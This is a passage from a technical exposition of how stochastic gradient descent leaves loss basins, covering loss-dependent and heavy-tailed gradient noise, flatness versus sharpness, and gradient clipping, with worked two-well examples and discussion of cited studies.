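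The theory itself implies that width is what matters in a parabolic well. If the barrier lies at distance w from a minimum of curvature k, the climb is kw²/2. With noise variance k/s, the transition cost is

2 × (kw²/2) / (k/s) = sw²,

and the curvature cancels. Both the pull towards the minimum and the noise variance are proportional to k, so the iterates form a cloud of width √(η/(2s)) around every minimum, sharp or flat. Between barriers of equal height, a flat minimum has the advantage because its basin is wider.

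If the variance grows as k^1.4 instead, the cost is proportional to w²k^(−0.4), so a flatter minimum has a higher cost even at equal width. A sevenfold difference in curvature, as between wells A and B of the two-well example, changes the cost by a factor of about 2.2. The 2026 measurements compared directions within a network, so applying them to a comparison between minima is an extrapolation.

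### The logarithm of the loss

Xie and colleagues' formula gives two wells the same exit time if their curvatures and barrier heights match, even if one has a much lower loss. But noise proportional to the loss is weaker in the lower well. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared SGD with two models of it on a two-dimensional loss, with 100 runs of 500 steps each. The model whose noise variance grew with the loss escaped about as often as SGD, while the model with constant noise did not reproduce SGD's escape rate.

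Mori and colleagues derived what the loss factor does to the exit time. Their diffusion is

dX = −∇f dt + √(2ηf H/s) dW.

They measure its progress with a clock that runs at speed f, so that dτ = f dt. In the new time the drift is −∇f/f = −∇log f, and the factor f disappears from the noise:

dX = −∇log f dτ + √(2ηH/s) dW.

SGD thus moves like a diffusion with constant noise on the logarithm of the loss. Kramers' method then gives the exit rate, in the original time, as

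(√(k_a|k_b|)/2π) (f_b/f_a)^(−(s/(ηk_a) + 1 − n/2)),

where f_a and f_b are the losses at the minimum and the saddle, and n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The "power law" in the paper's title refers to the loss ratio. As a function of η the rate is still of the form exp(−cost/η), with

cost = (s/k_a) log(f_b/f_a).

Climbs of equal height can therefore have very different effective barriers. At the same curvature, the effective barrier for a climb from a loss of 0.01 to 0.11 is 25 times as high as for one from 1.0 to 1.1, because log(0.11/0.01) is 2.4 and log(1.1/1.0) is 0.095.

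n matters because the loss and the noise can rise together in any of n directions. If all n curvatures equal k, the stationary density is proportional to f^(−1−s/(ηk)). The volume of the region where the loss is below f grows roughly as f^(n/2) well above the minimum. When n exceeds 2(s/(ηk) + 1), the volume grows faster than the density falls, and SGD no longer stays near the minimum. Mori and colleagues infer that SGD favors minima with fewer large eigenvalues, as well as minima with smaller eigenvalues.

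Their experiments tested how the loss fluctuates within a well, not how SGD crosses between wells. It is hard to tell when a network has crossed a barrier, so they counted the steps until the loss first exceeded a threshold. In a linear regression, which has only one minimum, the times followed the predicted power of the threshold. They also followed a power law in a network with 7,861 parameters, where the largest eigenvalue was 95.6 and the theory fit the results with n = 9. Estimates of n were about 10 from the Hessian spectrum and 12.7 from another method, so the value used was partly fitted.

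In several dimensions the derivation also has a gap. It requires log f to be a sum of functions of one coordinate each. Mori and colleagues infer this from the assumption that the Hessian eigenvectors do not change within the basin, but that assumption makes f such a sum, not log f. The formula does not need this condition in one dimension, or when the curvatures are all equal, as they nearly were in the linear regression. With unequal curvatures, SGD might leave the basin more easily by first raising the loss in another direction, since this strengthens the noise in every direction.

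In one dimension, the effective barrier is always the integral of 2f′/σ² over the climb, but in several dimensions the corresponding vector 2Σ(x)⁻¹∇f need not be the gradient of any function. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that SGD therefore need not have a Gibbs distribution. Its long-run state can include steady circulating flows of probability, which an energy function of position cannot describe by itself.

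### The flatness lemma for SGD

Azizian and colleagues carried part of this analysis over to SGD itself. They first consider Gaussian noise whose variance σ²(f) is the same in every direction and depends on x only through the loss. Reversing the gradient flow works as it does for constant noise, and the energy of component i is, up to a constant,

E_i = V(f_i), with V′(f) = 2/σ²(f).

If σ²(f) = σ₁²(f + σ₀²), the energy is (2/σ₁²) log(f_i + σ₀²), so the logarithm of the loss appears without any change of time. As with constant noise, truncating the Gaussian at a large radius changes the energies very little.

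Because V increases with f, the lowest minimum still has the lowest energy. Noise that depends only on the loss therefore changes the share of time SGD spends near each minimum, but not the ranking of the minima. A flatter minimum can move up the ranking only if the noise also depends on the curvature.

Azizian and colleagues' flatness lemma covers that case. It assumes that near a minimum i the cumulant-generating function of the noise satisfies

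K(x, p) ≤ (σ²f(x)/2) ⟨p, Hp⟩,

and that log f is a sum of functions g_λ, one for each eigenvalue λ of H. Then, for small δ, the energy of every other component j satisfies

E_j ≥ min Σ_λ 2(g_λ(x) − g_λ(i))/(λσ²),

where the minimum runs over all points x at distance δ from component i, and g_λ(i) is the value of g_λ there. The cost of leaving i enters the energy of every other component, and the right-hand side is a lower bound on the cost of getting as far as distance δ.

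The eigenvalues appear in the denominator, so Azizian and colleagues conclude that a flatter minimum raises the energies of all its competitors. They add that flatness matters more than depth, which enters only through a logarithm. This holds if the rise in log f at distance δ stays the same while λ shrinks. In a one-dimensional parabolic well with minimum loss f_i, the bound is

(2/(λσ²)) log(1 + λδ²/(2f_i)) ≈ δ²/(σ²f_i)

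for small δ, and λ cancels as it did in the theory of Xie and colleagues. At larger distances the logarithm grows more slowly than λδ², so a flat well costs more to leave than a sharp one of the same width.

A companion result shows that a minimum i becomes the ground state, whatever its loss, if the noise near it is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere. SGD then reaches i easily and rarely leaves it, so i has the lowest energy.

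### The two-well example with minibatch noise

In the two-well example, let the noise variance be h·f(x), with h equal to the approximate curvature of each well: 12.5 in A and 1.73 in B. This is the loss-times-Hessian formula for a batch of two examples. The cost of leaving a well is the integral of 2f′/(hf), which is

(2/h) log(loss at the top of the barrier / loss at the minimum).

This is 0.16 × log 11 ≈ 0.38 for A and 1.157 × log 2.75 ≈ 1.17 for B. The table also gives the values for constant noise and for noise that depends only on the curvature, with variance h/2 throughout each well.

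| Noise variance | Cost of leaving A | Cost of leaving B | Larger share at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | A, by a factor of about e¹² |
| h/2 | 0.32 | 1.62 | B, by a factor of about e²⁶ |
| h·f | 0.38 | 1.17 | B, by a factor of about e^15.7 |

B now has the larger share of the time by a factor of about 6.8 million, despite its higher loss. SGD leaves A quickly because the noise there has variance 1.25 at the minimum and 13.75 near the top of the barrier. The exponential factor of the exit time is about 2,000 steps for A and 10¹⁰ for B. If the variance were c·f with the same c in both wells, the effective barriers would be 4.8/c for A and 2.0/c for B, and A would have the larger share because of its lower loss. But the curvature is more than seven times as high in A, which outweighs the effect of the lower loss.

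The prefactors increase B's advantage. In the one-dimensional diffusion, the weight of a well is proportional to 1/σ² and 1/√V″ at the minimum, where V is the potential whose rise is the barrier to escape. B gains a factor of 1.8 from its weaker noise and a factor of 2 from its smaller V″, which together raise the ratio to about 25 million.

For a parabolic loss with equal curvatures and noise of this form, the gradient-to-noise ratio in the assumptions of Azizian and colleagues equals the batch size, so a batch of two is too small to meet the assumption on that ratio, even in one dimension. Capping the noise outside the region between the two minima meets the assumption and leaves the exit costs unchanged. At η = 0.05, the climb out of A still takes only a few steps, so its cost is only a rough guide.

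### Minima without noise

The effective barrier to leaving A grows without limit as A's minimum loss goes to zero. With h fixed at 12.5, A regains the larger share of SGD's time once its minimum loss falls below about 0.0007. If the noise variance falls as the square of the loss, as Mori and colleagues observed for small cross-entropy losses, the barrier grows like 1/f_a instead of log(1/f_a).

If the squared loss at a minimum is exactly zero, the noise vanishes there and an iterate that reaches the minimum stays. Kramers' law assumes constant noise, so it gives a finite exit time even in this case.

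SGD approaches such a minimum only if the minimum is stable under the random steps. Suppose a one-dimensional minimum has curvature 0 for half the examples and 2k for the other half, and each step uses one example. Each step then multiplies the displacement from the minimum by either 1 or 1 − 2ηk. The displacement shrinks towards zero if ηk is below 1 and grows if ηk is above 1, whereas full-batch gradient descent is stable up to ηk = 2. This is an instance of the stability criterion of Wu, Ma and E.

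If the minimum is stable, iterates near it approach it exponentially fast and may never leave the basin. If SGD can also leave every other basin and reach this one from all of them, each visit has some chance of being the last. SGD therefore eventually stays for good, and this minimum's long-run share of the time is 1. The width of the minimum affects how long this takes but not the share.

With two such minima, the invariant measure is not unique, because an SGD step leaves a distribution concentrated on either one unchanged. The long-run division then depends on which minimum SGD reaches first, and hence on the starting point. For small η, a run that starts in a third well first reaches, with overwhelming probability, the minimum with the lower transition cost from that well. The transition costs out of the two minima no longer affect the division.

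The theorems on exponential shares do not apply here, because they require a positive definite noise covariance and a finite barrier to leaving each minimum, and these minima have neither. Both conditions are needed. The theorems imply that all invariant measures have the same exponents, but here two distributions concentrated on different minima are both invariant and have different exponents.

For connected global minima, Azizian and colleagues cite a result by Wojtowytsch on the diffusion approximation. If the noise vanishes on a manifold of global minima, the invariant measure concentrates on that manifold, and Wojtowytsch describes its limit there. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and contradictory labels usually prevent an exact fit, so some noise remains at the minimum. The exit times are then finite but may be far longer than any training run, so training can get stuck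 in a basin well before the loss reaches zero.

### When SGD prefers a sharper minimum

Within a connected set of minima, SGD has no barriers to cross, and a weak systematic drift decides where it goes. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive this drift by asking which loss gradient flow would have to follow to imitate SGD's finite steps. One step on a loss ℓ moves x by −η∇ℓ. Gradient flow over the same time η moves it by −η∇ℓ + (η²/2)∇²ℓ∇ℓ, because the gradient changes along the way. Adding (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖² to ℓ cancels the difference at order η². Averaged over minibatches, the modified loss is

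f(x) + (η/4) (‖∇f(x)‖² + tr Σ(x)).

At a minimum, ∇f is zero, so among minima of equal loss SGD drifts towards those where the total noise variance, tr Σ, is smallest. Ziyin and colleagues call the added penalty an effective entropy. When they cut the step size while training an image classifier, the gradients grew, as the theory predicts when the penalty weakens.

If the loss-times-Hessian formula holds, then tr Σ = (2f/s) tr H, and the drift leads to the flattest minimum, meaning the one with the smallest Hessian trace. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that this fails when a model has several outputs and some have noisier labels than others. They solve the problem exactly for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The labels come from a fixed linear map plus random noise. Many choices of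 the matrices have the same product, and so the same loss, but very different curvatures.

A small case shows the mechanism. Let the network have two inputs of variance 1, two outputs and two layers, and let the correct map be the identity. Restrict the second matrix to have diagonal entries a₁ and a₂, so that the first has entries 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 on the first output and 100 on the second. For a batch of one, the two quantities are

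tr H = 2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²),

tr Σ = 101(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2(a₁² + 100a₂²).

The Hessian trace is smallest, at 8, when a₁ = a₂ = 1, where the noise variance is 404. The noise variance is smallest, at about 313, when a₁² ≈ 7.1 and a₂² ≈ 0.71. The Hessian trace there is 18.7, more than twice its lowest value, which agrees with the general formula of Xu and colleagues. A large a₁ adds little noise because the first output's labels are accurate, but the Hessian trace weights both outputs equally. If both outputs had the same label noise, tr Σ would be proportional to tr H, and both would be smallest at the same values of a₁ and a₂.

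For a batch of one, tr Σ lies between λ_min tr H and λ_max tr H, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the label noise covariance. The paper states this inequality with the two traces swapped. When the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs, the bounds coincide and SGD selects the flattest solution. As the ratio λ_max/λ_min grows, the selected solution can become arbitrarily sharp. Earlier theories that found a preference for flatness under label noise considered a single output, for which λ_min and λ_max are always equal.

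Xu and colleagues also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which supports the claim that minibatch noise causes it. The theory gives the minima of the modified loss to first order in η but does not prove that SGD reaches them. At larger step sizes, higher-order terms could reverse the effect, and Ziyin and colleagues note that the next term pushes towards flatter solutions.

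Uneven label noise also affects how SGD divides its time between separate basins. The expected time to leave a parabolic well of curvature k and width w grows exponentially with kw²/v when the noise has constant variance v along the way out. If the steep direction of a sharp well changes only predictions with accurate labels, v is smaller than the loss-times-Hessian formula gives, and SGD stays there longer. In the two-well example, A regains the larger share of the time if the noise variance in A is less than about a third of h·f, or if the variance in B is more than about three times h·f, with the other well's variance unchanged in each case.

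## Heavy-tailed noise and jumps between basins

If the chance of a noise value above x falls only as a power of x, SGD leaves a basin in a single very large step. How long it stays then depends on the distance to the edge of the basin, not on the height of the barrier. Exit times grow as the same power of 1/η for every basin, so each basin keeps a fixed share of the time as the learning rate η shrinks. Researchers disagree about whether the gradient noise of neural networks has such tails.

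### Power laws and the tail index

Let H(x) = P(|Z| > x) be the chance that the noise exceeds x in size. The noise has tail index α if H is regularly varying with index −α, which means that for every t > 0,

H(tx)/H(x) → t^(−α) as x → ∞.

Doubling a large threshold therefore divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^α. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, with H(x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. The definition also allows H to include factors that change more slowly than any power of x, such as log x.

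A smaller α means a heavier tail. The average of |Z|^p is finite for p < α and infinite for p > α, so noise with α between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but infinite variance. Noise with α = 3 has finite variance but is still heavy-tailed. The large deviation method used for light-tailed noise fails in both cases.

### A single big jump

Suppose SGD sits at a minimum whose basin ends at distance w to the right. The gradient there is zero, so one step crosses the edge if −ηZ > w. For symmetric noise and small η, the chance of this is

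½H(w/η) ≈ ½ w^(−α) H(1/η).

SGD could also cross in two jumps of about w/2, but the second would have to come within about 1/η steps, before the gradient pulls the iterate back. This multiplies the probability of a single-jump crossing by a factor of order H(1/η)/η, or about η^(α−1), which goes to zero with η if α > 1. A gradual climb made of many moderate steps is rarer still. The most likely crossing is therefore one large jump, an example of what probabilists call the principle of a single big jump.

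When η is small, SGD under Gaussian noise is far more likely to climb out of a basin gradually than to jump out in one step, because the probability of a one-step jump falls as exp(−w²/(2η²σ²)), whereas under heavy-tailed noise it falls only as η^α.

The barrier height has no effect because the iterate jumps over the points in between and lands beyond the edge of the basin. The gradient flow then carries it down to the new minimum.

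### Equations driven by jumps

Mathematicians first worked out the consequences in continuous time, with Lévy processes in place of Brownian motion. A Lévy process L has independent, identically distributed increments and can jump. Its Lévy measure gives the rate of jumps of each size. In one dimension, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2018), in *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions*, studied

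dX = −f′(X) dt + ε dL,

where H(u) now stands for the rate of jumps larger than u and varies regularly with index −α. The loss has minima m₁ < … < mₙ, separated by maxima s₁ < … < sₙ₋₁.

The proof splits the noise into large and small jumps. Even added up over long stretches of time, the small jumps have a probability of at most exp(−1/ε^p), for some p > 0, of moving the process more than a vanishing distance. Between large jumps, the process therefore follows the gradient flow and stays near a minimum.

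If time is measured in units of 1/H(1/ε), the process converges as ε → 0 to a continuous-time Markov chain Y on the minima. For symmetric jumps, the rate at which Y moves from mᵢ to mⱼ is

qᵢⱼ = ½ | |sⱼ₋₁ − mᵢ|^(−α) − |sⱼ − mᵢ|^(−α) |.

Each term is the rate of jumps that pass one edge of basin j, so the difference is the rate of jumps that land inside it. For an outermost basin, the term for the missing edge is zero. The chain can move directly between distant basins because a large jump can pass over the ones in between.

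Under Gaussian noise, the exit times from the two wells of a double-well loss differ by an exponential factor. On the time scale for leaving the shallower well, the limiting chain moves to the deeper well and stays there. With heavy-tailed jumps in both directions, all exit times have the same order, and the chain keeps returning to every minimum. If jumps to the left are negligible compared with jumps to the right, the chain ends up in the rightmost minimum and stays there, however shallow that minimum is.

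Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban applied this theory to SGD in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), assuming that each coordinate of the gradient noise follows a symmetric α-stable law. Stable laws are the possible limits of suitably scaled sums of independent, identically distributed variables. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, and all others have infinite variance. SGD then corresponds to ε = η^((α−1)/α) σ, where σ is the scale of the noise. The exit time is of order ε^(−α), or η^(−(α−1)), in flow time, which is of order η^(−α) steps. For two wells at distances w₁ and w₂ from the barrier, the second well's share of the time is (w₂/w₁)^α times the first's.

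### From the equation to SGD

This argument needs the continuous equation to have the same exit times as the recursion. In *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) derive explicit conditions on the step size η under which this holds. They compare a Lévy-driven equation, which also has a Brownian term, with its discretisation, and follow both until they leave a ball of radius a around a minimum. Up to an error C + δ, the probability that the recursion has not left the ball after K steps lies between the probabilities that the continuous process has not left balls of radius a − ξ and a + ξ by time Kη.

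The conditions bound η above by several powers of δ/t, including (δ/t)^(2/γ), so a longer time horizon t requires a much smaller step size. The exponent γ measures the smoothness of the gradient, which may change by at most a multiple of r^γ over a distance r. The conditions also require γ to lie between 1/2 and the smaller of 1/√2 and α/2.

For SGD, these conditions do not hold all the way to the exit time. With α = 1.5, leaving takes a flow time of order η^(−1/2), so the cap on the step size is at most of order η^(1/γ). For small η this cap is below η, so no small step size satisfies the condition. The error C is also a problem, because as η shrinks with t fixed, one of its terms tends to 1 − exp(−ct(ε/ξ)^α), where c depends on α and the dimension. This term is small only for times well below the exit time, which is of order (a/ε)^α. The theorem therefore supports the analogy over shorter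 times but does not show that SGD follows the exit law.

Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, avoided the continuous equation and analysed the recursion directly in one dimension. They allowed any α > 1, so the variance may be finite. Wang and Rhee extended the result to several dimensions and to noise that depends on position, in their Corollary 3.3. Their recursion is

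xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ) + ησ(xₙ)Zₙ₊₁,

where σ(x) is a matrix that sets the strength and orientation of the noise. They assume the following:

- Z averages to zero, its length has tail index α > 1, and large values can point in every direction.
- The matrix σ(x) is never singular, so noise is present everywhere and in every direction.
- Both ∇f and σ are bounded and change at most in proportion to distance.
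- Jumps from a minimum land exactly on a basin boundary with rate zero.

Then, as η → 0, the position of SGD after t/H(1/η) steps converges to a Markov chain Y on all the minima. Its generator, the matrix of its transition rates, has the entries

q(i, j) = ∫ 1{mᵢ + σ(mᵢ)w ∈ Iⱼ} ν(dw) for i ≠ j, and q(i, i) = −Σⱼ q(i, j), with the sum over j ≠ i,

where Iⱼ is the basin of mⱼ. The measure ν gives the rate S(A) r^(−α) to jumps longer than r with directions in a set A, and S is the distribution of the directions of large noise values. The rate from i to j is thus the rate of jumps from mᵢ that land in Iⱼ. Only the noise at the minimum itself matters, because SGD is almost always close to a minimum when the jump comes.

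In two or more dimensions, the exit rate is proportional to the average of r^(−α) over all directions, where r is the distance from the minimum to the edge of the basin in each direction. This assumes that a straight line from the minimum crosses the edge only once. If σ is the identity, α = 1.5 and jumps in the plane are equally likely in all directions, SGD stays in an infinitely long valley only about 1.8 times as long as in a disc whose radius is half the valley's width, because most jumps long enough to leave the disc also cross the valley's sides. With more dimensions, one narrow direction matters less, since a jump in a random direction usually has only a small component along it.

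Wang and Rhee prove that the joint distribution of SGD's positions at any finite set of positive times approaches that of Y. They also prove that whole paths converge if the distance between two paths is the time average of the gap between them. Brief excursions, such as the slide of about 1/η steps into a new minimum, don't affect this distance in the limit because they take up a vanishing fraction of the time unit 1/H(1/η). The fraction of time SGD spends in each basin over T/H(1/η) steps therefore converges in distribution to the fraction for Y over time T. This limiting fraction is random for fixed T and settles at the basin's probability under the stationary distribution of Y only as T grows.

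This result takes η to zero before T grows, so it describes the invariant measure of SGD at a fixed small η only under two further conditions. The convergence must be uniform over starting points in any bounded region, and the invariant measures must not lose probability to infinity as η shrinks.

Without a bound on the gradient, the equation and the recursion can behave differently. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich assume that the gradient grows faster than linearly, which brings the continuous process back quickly after a huge jump. After such a jump, SGD on the same loss diverges instead. On the double well (1 − x²)²/4 with η = 0.05, a gradient step from any point beyond |x| ≈ 6.4 lands farther from zero on the other side. With Pareto noise of index 1.5, SGD jumps that far from a minimum about once in 1,400 steps. Wang, Oh and Rhee avoid the problem by projecting the iterate back into a fixed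 interval after every step.

Their simulation used a test function with minima at −1.51, −0.66, 0.49 and 1.32, separated by maxima at −1.3, 0.2 and 0.7. With noise of index 1.2 and η = 0.001, SGD visited all four wells in ten million steps and spent more time in the two wide ones, the second and fourth. Solving the generator for these distances gives long-run shares of about 13%, 42%, 5% and 39% from left to right, so the wide wells get about four fifths of the time.

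### The two-well example with heavy-tailed noise

In the two-well example, the barrier is at distance 0.4 from A and 0.9 from B. Let the noise be symmetric with α = 1.5. Jumps away from the barrier stay in the same basin, so only half of the large jumps count, and the exit rates are

q_A = ½ × 0.4^(−1.5) ≈ 1.98 and q_B = ½ × 0.9^(−1.5) ≈ 0.59

per unit of 1/H(1/η) steps. In the stationary distribution the flows balance, π_A q_A = π_B q_B, so

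π_B = q_A/(q_A + q_B) ≈ 0.77.

SGD spends about 77% of its time in B for every small η, although B has a higher loss and a lower barrier. The next table compares the exit times for Pareto noise, H(x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, with the exponential factors for Gaussian noise of variance 1.

| Step size η | Leaving A, power law | Leaving B, power law | Leaving A, Gaussian | Leaving B, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
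| 0.05 | 45 steps | 150 steps | e⁴⁰ | e²⁸ |
| 0.01 | 510 | 1,700 | e²⁰⁰ | e¹⁴⁰ |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 54,000 | e²⁰⁰⁰ | e¹⁴⁰⁰ |

Dividing the step size by 100 multiplies both power-law exit times by 1,000 and leaves their ratio at 3.4. At η = 0.05 the figures are rough, because SGD needs a few dozen steps to settle in B and stays there for only 150 steps. At η = 0.001 it settles within a few thousand steps, well before it jumps.

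The ratio of time spent in B to time spent in A is 2.25^α, so B gets 69% of the time at α = 1, 84% at α = 2 and 98% at α = 5. Lighter power-law tails favor the wider basin more strongly, but SGD also takes longer to leave a basin. For Pareto noise with α = 5 and η = 0.001, leaving A takes about 2 × 10¹³ steps.

When the noise varies with position, the exit rate from each basin is proportional to the noise scale at its minimum raised to the power α. If that scale is proportional to the square root of the curvature, as may be roughly true for minibatch noise, the exit rate from A rises by a further factor of 7.2^0.75 ≈ 4.4 relative to B, and B's share rises to 94%. If instead the noise at B were twice as strong as at A, B's share would fall to 54%.

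A narrow basin never disappears from this picture, however small η becomes. That changes with gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step.

### Is gradient noise heavy-tailed?

With a finite dataset, a minibatch gradient takes only finitely many values at any given x, so the noise is bounded and can follow a power law at most up to some largest value. Once η is so small that a jump across the basin would need a larger value, exit times again grow exponentially in 1/η. Jumps therefore matter in practice only if noise values of size w/η occur often enough during a training run.

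Şimşekli and colleagues reported very heavy tails in 2019. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs, and a convolutional network on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. At regular intervals they subtracted the full gradient from each minibatch gradient, pooled the entries of all the resulting vectors, and estimated α from them. The estimates were 1.1–1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR10 and 1.0–1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform well. Larger batches barely changed the estimate, as expected under a stable law, because averaging independent stable values changes their scale but not α.

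Their estimator rests on the same property. The sum of K₁ independent stable values is typically K₁^(1/α) times as large as one value, so

1/α̂ = (mean of log|Y| − mean of log|X|) / log K₁,

where the X are the pooled values and each Y is a sum of K₁ of them. It gives the right answer if the values really are independent and follow one stable law. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that it says nothing reliable if they do not, and that the coordinates of a gradient in a large network are not independent with a common distribution.

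Even purely Gaussian noise, for which α = 2, can give a lower estimate. If all the coordinates in a block are perfectly correlated and have the same scale, each sum is K₁ times a single value, and α̂ = 1. If the coordinates are independent but the logarithms of their standard deviations are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, then K₁ = 1,000 gives α̂ ≈ 1.55. Estimates between 1 and 2 therefore do not prove that the noise has infinite variance, or even that it is non-Gaussian.

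Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether the noise was Gaussian without estimating a tail index. At intervals during training, they drew 1,000 independent minibatches, projected their noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions, and applied standard normality tests. With a batch of 4,096 examples, the noise of the convolutional network ResNet18 looked Gaussian throughout training. With 256 it looked Gaussian at first but not later, and with 32 it never did. Noise that followed a heavy-tailed stable law at batch size 32 would still follow one at 4,096, so the results are evidence against such a law. They do not exclude a power law with finite variance, because each projection mixes many coordinates and hides unusual ones. A sample of 1,000 minibatches would also probably miss an event that happens once in 16,000 steps, and one such event is enough for SGD to leave well A at η = 0.001.

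In an extended paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues added a test of whether the noise follows a stable law. It compares the estimated α of the noise with that of sums of two and three noise values, which should be equal if the law is stable. The noise passed on MNIST but in some cases missed the threshold on CIFAR10, where the noise in some hidden layers was far from stable. Passing is weak evidence, because Gaussian noise with a different scale in each coordinate also passes if the test adds values from the same coordinate. The paper also corrected a histogram in the earlier paper, which had pooled noise from all of training. In the corrected version, the lengths of the noise vectors look roughly Gaussian at the first iteration and heavy-tailed at the last.

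*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) attributes much of the disagreement over heavy-tailed gradient noise to pooling values across parameters. In a small convolutional network with fixed parameters, the gradient values across parameters followed a power law. When each parameter's gradient was measured separately over 5,000 minibatches, its values passed as Gaussian for 66.8% of the parameters and as a power law for none. A jump out of a basin needs an unusual minibatch, so exit times depend on the variation across minibatches. Differences between parameters show only that some have larger gradients than others.

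*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) points out that fitting a stable law assumes infinite variance, and proves that the variance is finite for natural images. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that SGD noise is neither Gaussian nor stable.

Wang, Oh and Rhee, whose theory needs heavy-tailed noise, looked for it in five image-classification settings at the beginning, middle and end of training. Quantile plots put the tails between those of a normal and a lognormal distribution, lighter than any power law. The average excess over a threshold fell as the threshold rose, whereas under a power law it would grow without limit. Two more methods estimate a tail index whether or not the tails follow a power law. One gave values between 5.0 and 35.1, and the other almost never gave a value below 2. Even if these indices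 were accurate, jumps would be much rarer than at α = 1.5. Wang, Oh and Rhee therefore add heavy-tailed noise artificially in their experiments.

Gradient noise in language models may differ from that in image classifiers. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured the noise in nanoGPT, a small language model, during training on C4, a large collection of web text. The paper plots quantiles for randomly chosen single coordinates, which avoids the pooling problem. The quantiles lie above those of a Gaussian, with a similar pattern in all layers. The plots show that the tails are heavier than Gaussian, but not that they follow a power law. The paper estimates the tail index with the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the same objections apply to that estimate.

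There is therefore good evidence that the noise is not Gaussian at small batch sizes, but only weak evidence that its variance is infinite. Wang and Rhee (2025) write that both the presence of heavy tails and the methods for detecting them are still debated.

### Heavy-tailed iterates without heavy-tailed noise

Some of the confusion comes from a different phenomenon. The long-run distribution of the iterates can have power-law tails even if the gradient noise at every fixed x does not. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) illustrates this with a one-parameter regression on standard normal data X and Y. With a step size of 1/2 and one example per step, SGD follows

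W′ = (1 − X²/2) W − XY/2.

At any fixed W the noise has exponential tails, which are lighter than any power law. But when |X| > 2, which happens in about 4.6% of steps, the factor multiplying W, 1 − X²/2, exceeds 1 in absolute value. A few such steps close together can make W very large. The iterates therefore have a power-law tail with index about 2.9, the value of α at which the average of |1 − X²/2|^α equals 1. Even here, where the power law is proven, a statistical test on a long simulated run could not reject a lognormal tail.

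*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* finds the same effect in a diffusion whose noise variance grows with the squared distance from the minimum. The noise is Gaussian at every point, but the stationary density falls only as a power of the distance.

Wang, Oh and Rhee point out that the tail index of the iterates depends on the step size η and the batch size, while the tail index of the noise at a fixed batch size doesn't depend on η. In the diffusion of Mori and colleagues, where the noise grows with the loss, the stationary density has a power-law tail that becomes lighter as η shrinks. The time to leave a basin is still exponential in 1/η and still depends on the loss at the barrier. SGD reaches the edge through a series of growing steps, not a single jump. Power-law iterates are therefore not evidence that exit times are polynomial or that barrier height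 has no effect.

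## Heavy-tailed noise with gradient clipping

Gradient clipping caps the length of each SGD step at a threshold b. If the edge of a basin is farther than b from its minimum, SGD needs several large jumps in quick succession to leave, instead of one, and the exit time grows as a higher power of 1/η, where η is the learning rate. As η shrinks, SGD spends nearly all its time in the basins that take the most jumps to leave.

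### The clipped recursion and the jump number

Clipped SGD follows

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + φ_b(−η∇f(xₙ) + ησ(xₙ)Zₙ₊₁),

where φ_b shortens any vector longer than b to length b and keeps its direction. The matrix σ(x) again sets the strength and orientation of the noise, and Z has tail index α > 1. For small η, clipping almost never changes a step, because only noise of size about b/η or more produces a step that long. In between, SGD follows the gradient flow as it would without clipping.

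The jump number J of a basin is the least number of jumps of length at most b, with gradient flow in between, that lead from the minimum out of the basin. In one dimension,

J = ⌈r/b⌉,

the distance r from the minimum to the nearest edge, divided by b and rounded up. With b = 0.5, a basin with r = 0.4 has J = 1 and one with r = 0.6 has J = 2.

In several dimensions, ⌈r/b⌉ is only an upper bound on the number of jumps needed to escape, because the flow can carry the iterate towards the edge of the basin between jumps. In a curved valley, a jump may put the iterate on a flow line that passes close to the edge before turning towards the minimum, and a second jump from there can be enough. If the flow never moves away from the minimum anywhere in the basin, the one-dimensional formula holds again, as Wang and Rhee (2026) note in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*.

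### How the exit time depends on the jump number

A jump comparable to the width of a basin again has probability of order H(1/η) per step, where H(x) is the chance that the noise exceeds x in size. The expected number of such jumps in the roughly 1/η steps that the gradient takes to undo one is

λ(η) = H(1/η)/η,

which is of order η^(α−1) and goes to zero with η.

To leave a basin with jump number J, SGD can make the first jump at any step, with probability of order H(1/η). Each of the other J − 1 jumps has to come within about 1/η steps of the one before, which has probability of order λ(η). The chance of starting a successful exit at a given step is therefore of order

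H(1/η) λ(η)^(J−1) = η λ(η)^J ≈ η^(J(α−1)+1),

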